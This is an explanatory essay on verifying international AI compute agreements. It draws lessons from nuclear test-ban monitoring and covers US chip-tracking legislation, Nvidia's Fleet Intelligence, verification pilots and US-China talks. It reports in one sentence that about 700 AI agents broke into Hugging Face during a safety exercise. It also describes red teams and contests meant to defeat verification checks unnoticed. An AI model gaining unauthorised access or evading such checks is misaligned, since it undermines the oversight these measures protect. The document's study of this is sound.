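The second trial exposed problems that a working system would have to fix. The group's report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991) says about a fifth of the 65,000 signal reports missed their deadline. Analysts couldn't match more than half of the reported signals to any event, partly because about half of the stations were in or near Europe and picked up many small local disturbances, such as quarry blasts. Final lists of events, due within seven days, generally arrived a day or two late. Only about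 40 per cent of the events on those lists were reported by all four centres, even though the centres used the same data.

The group used a single centre, in Arlington, for the third trial, in which more than 50 countries took part. The centre's staff added new functions every few months. The centre had grown out of a computing facility that the US seismic research programme had supported in the 1980s. That programme had survived a fall in its budget from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979.

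Formal negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in January 1994, and the third trial ran during the last 20 months of the talks. Late in 1995 the negotiators asked the group for technical material on the treaty's monitoring system. Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995) describe a meeting called mainly to recommend the auxiliary seismic stations. The treaty's final design has 50 primary stations that send data continuously, 120 auxiliary stations that send it on request, and one data centre, in Vienna. The centre took over the software from Arlington in stages until early 2002, and several scientists who had trained in Arlington continued to support the centre's work.

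Three other networks detect sound waves in the air, sound waves in the ocean, and radioactive particles and gases. Ringdal (1996), who was the group's scientific secretary throughout its existence, called seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies and gave the group much of the credit.

The negotiators finished the treaty in less than three years. The group's work must have saved them time, since they could choose from stations already in operation and didn't have to argue about whether such a network was possible. The end of the Cold War also helped, because it had removed much of the reason for testing. The group had done little work on the most sensitive question, and said in 1991 that it hadn't yet addressed how to tell explosions from earthquakes. Under the treaty, each government decides for itself whether an event was a nuclear test.

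### Measuring each other's tests

The United States and the Soviet Union had meanwhile quarrelled over an easier rule, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The United States hadn't ratified it, but in the 1980s it accused the Soviets of probably exceeding the limit. Much of the dispute concerned the difference in rock between the two main test sites. By the later formulas in the table above, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons had a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 470 kilotons. US officials allowed for some of this difference but disagreed about how much.

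The American solution was to measure the explosion from close by. Engineers would lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave would crush the cable as it spread, shortening it, and the speed of the shortening would show the size of the explosion. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements, which didn't require foreigners to set up equipment next to their weapons.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried both methods on real tests. A Soviet team measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August, and an American team measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Each side made its own measurements, so the scientists could compare the results. They could then check the seismic formulas against an explosion of known size at each site. The teams also learned how to work at a rival's most secret sites with equipment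 that the host had examined.

Less than two years later, on 1 June 1990, the two presidents signed a new verification protocol to the 1974 treaty. It allowed cable measurements and seismic monitoring inside the host country for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons, and on-site inspections for those above 35. The treaty took effect on 11 December 1990, but the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October, so American teams never used the new rights on a Soviet explosion.

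### Finished designs without a treaty in force

The comprehensive treaty is still not in force because all 44 states listed in its text must ratify it first. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles.

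The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not yet in force. It recorded North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, when it was still incomplete. But nobody can use the treaty's right to on-site inspections until the treaty enters into force. The CTBTO, which runs the network, has also said that it cannot bring a possible nuclear explosion to the attention of the United Nations before then. Until then, governments can use its data to make the case themselves.

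Another carefully prepared system was never used. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to let international inspectors confirm that plutonium from dismantled warheads stayed out of new weapons. Some of the plutonium was still in the form of weapon parts, whose shape and composition were secret, so inspectors couldn't look at the measurements.

The partners designed an information barrier to solve this. Detectors would measure the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside a sealed system would compare the readings with agreed limits to check, for example, the amount of plutonium and whether it was weapons-grade. The inspector would see only a light for yes or no. The owner had to be sure that no other information could get out, and the inspector had to be sure that the light showed the true result.

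By 2002 the three partners had developed much of the technology and drafted a model legal agreement, but neither government went on to put its plutonium under the system. Preparation had reduced the technical obstacles, but it couldn't make the governments want to use the system.

Preparing with rivals before a treaty still has supporters. VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024) describes a proposal Brazil and Norway were developing that year for a UN group of scientific and technical experts on verifying nuclear disarmament.

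### Where the comparison with compute breaks down

Amodo cites Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for work on AI verification. They are good examples of funding research early and testing equipment with a rival, but verifying nuclear tests was a very different physical problem.

An underground explosion sends out seismic waves, so Vela could improve the monitoring of Soviet tests without Soviet permission. A training run sends out no comparable signal of what the chips computed, so a verifier usually needs the owner's consent to install equipment. A compute treaty that, like the 1963 treaty, had no verification clause would work only for violations too large to hide from satellites and spies.

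Seismologists could also test their stations on thousands of earthquakes a year, and the GSE's trials relied mainly on them. Engineers can record ordinary AI work on their own chips, but they have few real examples of a state trying to disguise a forbidden training run, so they have to pay people to invent some. Lucid Computing, for instance, is running a test cluster of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including the failures.

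Rock also changes little, so the difference in surface waves that seismologists found in the 1960s was still useful in 1996. By contrast, Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year. If that continued for a decade, roughly the time Vela took to bring test monitoring up to the American standard of 1963, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 59,000. A device could still measure FLOP perfectly, but the original limit would no longer prevent much.

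A cap on training compute resembles the 150-kiloton limit more than a complete test ban, because the parties must measure an activity that is legal up to a point. They could easily repeat the argument over magnitude and yield. Two countries with different chips and number formats might count the same training run differently, and each would have reason to prefer the count that suited it. A joint trial, in which each side measured a run of known size in the other's data centre, could expose such differences before anyone made an accusation.

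The information barrier is a closer precedent than the seismograph for devices that check secret work. But it was used to check a few yes-or-no facts about a stationary object in a container, while a device that verifies a large training run has to track thousands of chips for months.

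## Chip tracking in the United States, 2025 and 2026

The first large attempt to check where AI chips go after their sale was a response to smuggling and didn't involve a treaty. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. In spring 2025 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who had designed chips as a physicist, told Reuters there were credible reports of smuggling, some of them not yet public. He said the technology to track the chips was readily available, much of it already inside Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May that there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*.

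### A bill with a 180-day deadline

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025, and eight House members from both parties introduced their version a week later. The Senate text, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on every controlled chip before export. It required only techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" at enactment, so it relied on existing tools.

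Exporters would also have to tell the department promptly if they had credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Within a year, the department would have to study stronger mechanisms, including ways to verify workloads, meaning what a chip is computing. The first set of requirements would cover only where chips were and who had them.

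That June, CNAS, a Washington think tank, similarly recommended that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China (CNAS 2025).

US authorities were already tracking some shipments by simpler means. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that they had secretly put location trackers in shipments they thought smugglers were likely to divert. Unlike a check based on signal delay, a tracker in a crate works while the chips are switched off. But foreign buyers would worry about finding hidden trackers.

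### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, twelve weeks after Cotton introduced the bill, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia had designed to meet US export rules for China. The regulator mentioned American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. Nvidia said in a post that December that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or back doors.

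China may have had commercial motives too, since doubts about Nvidia help Chinese chipmakers. But the bill had not become law, and the H20 was on sale before the bill was introduced. The proposal was still enough to make China question chips it had not affected. Nvidia could do little except deny the suspicion because so much of its design is secret, whereas an open design would at least have given Chinese engineers something to check.

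Some Americans also distrusted the idea. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that compulsory tracking could make the chips, including those that allies use, easier to attack. Other critics compared the bill to the Clipper chip. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigned for the bill, answered that Clipper let the government read private messages, while a location check doesn't decrypt anything. It added that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This might reassure an ally, but probably not China, since an American company would hold the data and be legally required to report suspicions to Washington.

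### What Fleet Intelligence measures

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional program, now called Fleet Intelligence, for monitoring large numbers of GPUs. The owner of a data centre installs a small software agent on its servers. The agent reports each GPU's power use, temperature, performance, faults and settings, so that staff can find problems early.

The program can also estimate a GPU's location by measuring how long signals take to travel between the GPU and Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that this is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. That is often enough to identify the country, but not to reliably tell two neighbouring buildings apart. According to daily.dev's *Introducing NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence for Real-Time GPU Fleet Visibility and Optimization*, the program can also verify a GPU's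 integrity cryptographically, but so far only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, which excludes the older H100 and H200.

Nvidia's description says the agent streams the readings to a managed cloud service, and the December 2025 post says Nvidia hosts the portal where customers view them. Korea JoongAng Daily reported instead that the program doesn't send its data directly to Nvidia, but the newspaper may have meant that Nvidia's staff don't routinely see each customer's readings. The agent's code is open source, so a customer can check what it collects, but the code doesn't show what happens to the data on Nvidia's servers.

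Nvidia designed the program for owners who want to look after their chips. An owner who wants to hide some chips can leave the agent off those machines, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. The program can help honest customers show where their chips are, and if a customer stops reporting, inspectors have a reason to visit.

### The "untested" objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It objected to "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and warned that rushing them into law could damage trust in American chips (SIA, 2026).

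Foster later gave a different account of what Nvidia thought. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises an interview he gave to MIT Technology Review that November. He said that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, they responded "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. Foster's account is unconfirmed, as Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment, but it is plausible because nearly a year earlier the company had announced a program that could estimate a chip's location.

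Tracking could be feasible and still be untested against smugglers. Customers who chose to install Fleet Intelligence had no reason to fool it, so their experience is weak evidence of how it would perform against someone who did. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, takes a middle position. It concludes that location checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also says that the checks have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

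CSET would start with a trial period in which companies choose their own methods. The Commerce Department could then make the best ones compulsory. CSET prefers a central system based on signal delay, with physical inspections to follow up leads, and wants a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia has such a conflict because it hosts Fleet Intelligence itself and earns money from the sales that the checks are supposed to police.

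Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that more accurate location tracking wouldn't show who is using a chip or for what. An American firm might be using a GPU in Singapore for ordinary cloud services, or a middleman linked to China might be using the same GPU to train a model.

Some companies supported the bill. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a letter to congressional leaders in which six companies argued that better verification would bring faster export approvals and larger sales.

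### Longer deadlines

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The vote followed recent federal charges over alleged chip smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* mentions charges against three Chinese nationals in November 2025 for allegedly smuggling chips through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026, prosecutors charged another three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars.

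But the committee's text also gave the Commerce Department more time. Rehman (2026) quotes the new deadlines in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and suspects that industry pressure lengthened them.

| Provision | May 2025 text | March 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on exported chips | Location verification within 180 days of enactment | Checks for illegal diversion within a year, by any of several methods |
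| Duty to report problems | Within 180 days | Within a year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within a year | Within two years |
| Use of those mechanisms | Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within two years of the study | Commerce may require them within two years of the study |
| Register of chips, locations and users | Optional | Optional |

If Congress had passed the original bill on the day Cotton introduced it, the first deadline would have been 4 November 2025. If the March text becomes law in December 2026, the first checks may not be compulsory until December 2027, and stronger ones may not be until the end of 2030.

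The March text lets the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of electronic checks. Rehman points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move evidence off site beforehand.

### November and December 2026

In early October 2026, Nvidia was still playing down chip diversion. The company told MIT Technology Review that the diversion uncovered so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

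Huang resigned on 12 November amid scrutiny of his links to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US and Singaporean authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled some of them to China. The company says it complies with export law. US officials also suspected one of its former executives, whom Huang knew, of links to Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies this, and nobody has publicly proved it. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, with President Trump's backing.

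A week later, the day before Huang was due to answer questions from House members, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling*. Nvidia also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery and created the post of chief compliance officer.

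Until then, it may have been unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for compliance. Lawmakers questioned Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, in separate closed sessions. *US lawmakers question Nvidia’s export control oversight after lawyer interview* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports Representative Gregory Meeks as saying that Huang named Teter as the person in charge of export controls, and that Teter said it wasn't really him. This is one lawmaker's account of private testimony, but if it is right, Nvidia might have had nobody to act on better tracking data.

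Huang testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* reports that he now says he believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He denied that the company had knowingly diverted any, and said it had no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating.

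Huang's account of Megaspeed shows that location checks can miss chips that are switched off. Computers often stayed in their boxes at data centres for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and Fleet Intelligence couldn't have located the chips during that time. Nvidia became suspicious because of an ordinary inspection. Its staff wanted to look inside the boxes, and according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026), Huang said that Megaspeed eventually seemed unwilling to let them check every one. Teter then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list.

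Meanwhile, Congress was preparing to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The House had passed its own version of the bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). House and Senate leaders then approved adding the chip measures to the final version. The last lawmaker whose agreement they needed, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, agreed shortly before Huang's hearing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators made few changes to the measures, though Congress had not yet published the final text.

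Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one also faces disputes unrelated to chips. Twelve senators want to remove provisions on military cooperation with Israel, according to Yeni Safak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. In early December the Chip Security Act was likely to become law but had not yet done so.

### What the pressure changed

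Nvidia announced its requirement almost 19 months after Cotton introduced the bill, but only 18 days after Huang's resignation. The crisis probably led the company to act when the earlier debate had not. Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence almost a year earlier but had made it optional for customers. In 2025 the company had led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. Foster said the scandal increased support for his bill among his colleagues.

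But the crisis didn't produce a new device. Nvidia required some customers to use Fleet Intelligence, a program that was already running, and Congress took up a bill that a committee had already revised and approved. Without Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia could have promised to develop something similar, as G42 did in February, but customers would have had nothing to install. The 2025 bill may even have encouraged Nvidia to add location estimates to the program, though the company presented it as a way to keep data centres running well.

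Because lawmakers were pressing to know whether chips had reached China, Fleet Intelligence was designed to address chip location. It can help some customers show where their chips are, but it doesn't show whether a chip is training a model or how much computing the training has used. Nvidia's requirement also doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, and any agreement between rival states would have to cover them.

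Adapting the program for such an agreement would take more than a software update, because several governments would have to trust the results. Fleet Intelligence provides evidence for the Commerce Department through servers that an American company runs, and China had objected to the idea of American tracking before any law required it. A version that China could accept would probably need a different operator, and code that both sides could inspect on the servers and in the data centre.

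The bill's optional register might be easier to reuse. Rehman notes that records of where exported chips are and who uses them could later help verify a treaty. American chips that stay in the United States would need a similar register.

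## Keeping a verification system ready for use

Fleet Intelligence was ready when Nvidia needed it because data-centre owners already wanted help looking after their chips. Equipment that proves compliance with a treaty has little market until there is a treaty, so somebody has to pay to keep it in working order. A government that suddenly wants to use it will also need a treaty text to sign, the legal power to enter data centres and people who can run the checks.

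| Needed besides the device | Who could provide it | How it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A list of claims to check | Governments, advised by AI companies | The main danger changes, for example from large training runs to automated research |
| Reference designs (complete designs that others can copy and test) | Engineering firms, universities and paid attackers | New chips and new attacks appear |
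| Draft agreement text | Diplomats, lawyers and researchers | Its limits no longer fit the technology |
| Conditions for activation | Governments that agree on them beforehand | Models pass a threshold before anyone acts on it |
| Legal authority | Legislatures and regulators | Companies move the work somewhere the law doesn't reach |
| Trained people | National AI institutes and arms-control agencies | Staff leave or get out of practice |
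| Upkeep | A permanent organisation with its own budget | Funding stops in quiet years |

### Choosing the claims

Engineers have some examples of claims to work on, but no official list. Besides claims about inference and safety tests, Amodo suggests a developer might prove that a training run used the agreed code and data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests proving that a company kept certain dangerous virology data out of its training set.

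Without guidance from governments, researchers have paid a lot of attention to proving which version of a model is running, which companies also find useful. On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop for more than 100 researchers and engineers. FAR.AI's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, reports strong interest in this kind of proof, which current methods seem able to provide. It would help auditors check whether the model in use is the one that passed the tests, and help companies notice if an insider had tampered with the model. Anthropic has promised a prototype that signs a model's outputs so that people can trace them to a particular set of weights.

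A government worried about secret training would learn little from that proof. The workshop left evidence about training, such as the amount of compute used, to future research. Commercial demand may therefore keep one part of a verification system up to date while the parts a treaty needs most fall behind.

### Pilots and attack teams

Amodo's pilot uses network taps to record the traffic of a rack of H200s and a replay method called DiFR to check it. The firm was still building the pilot when it described it after the open letter of July 2026, and it gave no results. A working pilot would show that taps and replay can operate together on real equipment, but it would be weak evidence of security until skilled people had tried to cheat it.

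Lucid Computing set up its H100 test site inside a research cluster for such attempts. The government-funded attack team has technical authority over the test plan. Otherwise, a start-up that develops verification tools might choose tests it expects to pass. The same July announcement included no findings from these attacks.

Narrower tools are further developed. Lawfare describes a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the privacy software developer OpenMined used existing confidential computing. It argues that the approach could work at scale today. FAR.AI's summary is more cautious, because confidential computing usually can't yet handle the largest models and is weak against a state that controls the building. Both assessments may be right, because Lawfare mainly discusses companies that cooperate with an oversight body.

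Speakers at the May workshop also described a Harvard prototype that tolerates the small differences between repeated runs of a model, and early attempts to classify a chip's workload from its power use. These are research results on single components, and nobody at the workshop presented a complete system that had survived a serious attack.

About 40 people at a smaller meeting in Berkeley, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, mostly agreed that a first complete system should combine add-on devices with a small, isolated cluster for checking. Cankaya, whose own system has this design, reports the discussion in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The participants thought small demonstrations could use ordinary commercial parts and still resemble the final equipment. Programmable network cards would be easier to experiment with but less secure than custom FPGAs.

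The group also found a possible conflict between network taps and plans to protect model weights. The strictest proposed security level for AI data centres has requirements for encrypted network traffic that could make it harder for taps to check. The group discussed workarounds, but the people writing security standards and the people designing taps still need to talk early. Otherwise, a data centre that met the standard might need rebuilding before anyone could verify it.

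### Who would maintain the equipment

IFP found that no organisation is responsible for having verification tools ready if governments need them soon. Its 2026 plan for managing automated AI research therefore proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI. The consortium would decide which claims to verify and by when, pay technical teams and advise negotiators. IFP thinks a charity could run the consortium, though the leading AI companies may not cooperate closely unless the government takes part.

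The plan's other recommendations on verification are:

- shared test hardware, since one rack can cost over $3 million and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions
- prizes for solving well-defined problems, such as telling training from inference by power readings, and a larger contest between teams
- a pilot data centre that combines the separate tools at an acceptable cost
- research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the National Science Foundation
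- better intelligence on where foreign competitors have large amounts of compute and how they use it

The contest is the most unusual proposal. Each team would get a cluster drawing less than about a megawatt, roughly 1,000 H100s, on which to run real AI work. The teams would make mock agreements with one another about how to use their chips, and could win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught or for proving that another team had broken one. This would test the agreements and the people as well as the devices, much as the trial exchanges of seismic data did. But the teams would have smaller budgets than a state, and some ways of hiding work may be possible only in much larger clusters.

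Test sites also need new hardware. Amodo and Lucid are using Nvidia's Hopper chips, which are already two generations behind. At IFP's price, buying one new rack a year would cost a little over $3 million, less than a twentieth of the $84 million a year that IFP wants Congress to give CAISI. Repeating the attacks on each new generation would probably cost more than the rack. At the May workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined an alternative that would use memory tests or cryptographic proofs of erasure instead of new devices in the data centre. Engineers would have less equipment to redesign, but they would still have to adjust the tests to each chip's speed.

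### Agreements drafted in advance

Chatham House, a London policy institute, proposed in 2026 that governments draft AI agreements before a crisis and keep them until leaders are willing to adopt them. It argues that crises seldom create new mechanisms and more often bring existing ones into use. The history of technology controls partly fits this argument. US officials proposed talks among nuclear suppliers before India tested its nuclear device, but the IAEA drafted its Additional Protocol only after the discoveries in Iraq.

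Chatham House sets three conditions for a draft to be useful:

1. States settle the core beforehand, including the main obligations, the wording, how to carry them out and, in general terms, how to handle compliance and enforcement.
2. The rest is modular, so that governments can choose the parts that suit the crisis and amend them later.
3. The bodies that will carry out the agreement are ready to use enforcement mechanisms that already exist, alone or together with new ones.

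The core of a compute agreement might be a duty to declare large clusters and allow agreed verification devices into them. Governments could then choose from modules such as a cap on training or a rule that certain chips do only inference. The third condition is the hardest to meet because no international body inspects AI data centres. The nearest existing bodies are national, such as export-control offices, and a rival government is unlikely to accept one of them as its inspector.

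The proposal makes drafting easier by leaving difficult questions about enforcement, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments come to approve the text. But these questions may take the longest to settle, so a draft that leaves them open may save less time than it seems to. In the 1963 test-ban talks, the two sides accepted inspections in principle but couldn't agree on how many there should be.

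Chatham House's main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. Chatham House says a full draft of the amendment, led by the United States, was ready years before governments were willing to act, which sped up the agreement. Informal talks alongside the official ones also let countries explore positions without committing to them.

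Chatham House describes a gradual political alignment rather than a sudden shock, so the example is stronger evidence that a draft can survive a long wait than that a draft helps in an emergency. Kigali also amended an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, whose members already had regular meetings and a procedure for making changes. Negotiators on AI compute would also have to create the meetings and the procedure.

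*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* already proposes limits and monitoring rules that a draft could use, though governments haven't negotiated them. Its limit of 10^24 FLOP for training could quickly become outdated. IFP thinks training may be getting at least ten times as efficient each year, much faster than the threefold estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. At a tenfold annual gain, a developer using 10^24 FLOP could achieve after two years what would have taken 10^26 FLOP at the start. Drafters could put the number in an annex that is easy to amend, in line with the second condition, and keep the rules on access in the main text.

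### When the system comes into use

Chatham House also wants states to agree on "red lines", meaning levels or types of AI risk they consider unacceptable. Crossing one would activate a prepared response. Within each country, the government could automatically gain temporary powers under specified conditions to demand data from companies or restrict their operations, with courts and transparency rules to prevent abuse.

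A serious incident is one kind of trigger. In July 2026, about 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes two specialists on what the two countries should report to each other. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group suggests including cases where an agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, which would cover an attack like this. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which might not cover it. Neither was proposing a trigger for data-centre inspections, which would presumably need a higher threshold and cause more argument.

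A trigger can also depend on what AI is able to do. IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and moving resources away from them once they pass a threshold. The main difficulty is measuring AI progress. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggest its recent Mythos models started a faster trend in AI abilities, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up as of August 2026. If a treaty took effect "when progress accelerates", the parties could disagree about whether it already had, and each could cite credible data.

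The parties therefore need to agree on the test and who runs it, as well as the threshold. Companies have most of the relevant information, so a trigger based on their reports also needs a legal duty to report.

### Legal powers and trained people

*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, reports that no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous abilities, though some states have passed such laws. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million.

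Chinese regulators have broader powers. They can inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, according to the analyst Poe Zhao, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. A model that a company kept for its own research might fall outside those rules. Outside evaluators have no enforceable right to stay inside a laboratory during training. Delo adds that several agencies share authority over AI, and that many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access.

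Letting a rival's inspectors into a data centre would probably require new laws in both countries and in others. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers use a lot of compute abroad. The White House has asserted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand, accessed through a cloud service. If so, an agreement that covered only American and Chinese territory would have missed that training run.

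The shortage of people may be easier to fix than the gaps in the law. Barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, even by what IFP calls optimistic measures. In 2026 organisations offered research grants, a week-long hackathon in Cambridge and an incubator for new verification groups, but these recruit researchers more than inspectors. Chatham House recommends scenario exercises to keep officials in practice. A joint exercise in a real data centre would also show whether the draft rules specify what an inspector should do when, say, a rack is missing or a tap has stopped working.

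### Developing equipment with a rival

Some of this work would be more credible if rivals did it together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether joint research could advance dangerous abilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that verification mechanisms may be suitable for such research.

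Verification suits joint work because the parties can divide it without showing each other their models. They can write the list of claims, the data formats and the test procedures together. Each can then build its own digital equipment and run trials on commercial chips with a publicly available model. In Cankaya's system, the only parts both sides must trust are the simple analogue ones, which either side can take apart. *If you can't trust then verify* similarly assumes that rivals will accept physical inspection but probably not a jointly made chip.

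Methods of attacking the equipment are harder to share, because a team that learns how to open a rival's tamper-resistant box could use that knowledge to cheat or spy. The parties could agree in advance to report every successful attack, but neither could be certain that the other had reported its best one. A sensible precaution would be to test copies that contain no working keys and to keep them away from real data centres.

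The most prominent joint work so far is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by a group of twelve from China, the United States and elsewhere and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November. It examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims, and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It also discusses how to advance research and development that both countries can trust. It concludes that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with officials and industry.

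*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* is still a sign of change in China. Cankaya reported after the Berkeley meeting that the country had essentially no community working on AI verification for treaties. In the paper, published in August 2026, Dong, of Tsinghua University, called for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and for cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model's weights. These resemble the commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that Western researchers have proposed.

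### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official talks are at an earlier stage. In mid-September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the idea of relying on Chinese promises about AI, saying "We don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China had set up an AI dialogue. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that he had also proposed a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. After Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month, the governments agreed to create a channel for such notifications.

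It wasn't working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), and warnings still depended largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said the next talks, in Shenzhen, would cover how to give warnings and share methods of testing advanced AI. After meeting Xi there, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details.

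An incident channel demands much less than verification because each government decides what to report and the other can't check it. But Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold and probably assign technical staff. Those staff and reporting laws could later support a verification regime.

IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures as well. They could begin by discussing which technologies they would use and whether they would inspect each other or rely on a third party. Neither would have to accept a limit on its AI development to discuss this.

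## The case for building early and the case for waiting

Talks between governments cost little, but secure enclosures, network taps and new chip circuits cost much more and take up the time of a very small group of specialists. Even people who expect governments to want verification one day disagree about how much of this equipment to build before then.

### Radical optionality

Legal researchers Winter and Bullock want governments to build up their ability to regulate AI now but avoid strict rules until the need is clear, an approach they call "radical optionality".

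They assume there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They don't argue for this, and a reader who is sure such AI won't arrive by then can ignore the rest. But their argument depends only on a possibility, so someone who puts the chance at one in ten can still follow it.

They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or what benefits and dangers they will bring. So detailed rules written today would probably address the wrong problems.

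Another premise is that governments will end up overseeing any technology with such large military uses. If so, failing to prepare would leave the job to unprepared officials, who might do it harshly and without helping the public. Similarly, IFP expects that if automated AI research starts to cause visible harm, public pressure will follow and could lead to crude measures such as a broad ban on new data centres.

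Finally, Winter and Bullock think building capacity takes years. Agencies have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share information, and obtain legal powers they can adapt. If they start only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a measured response.

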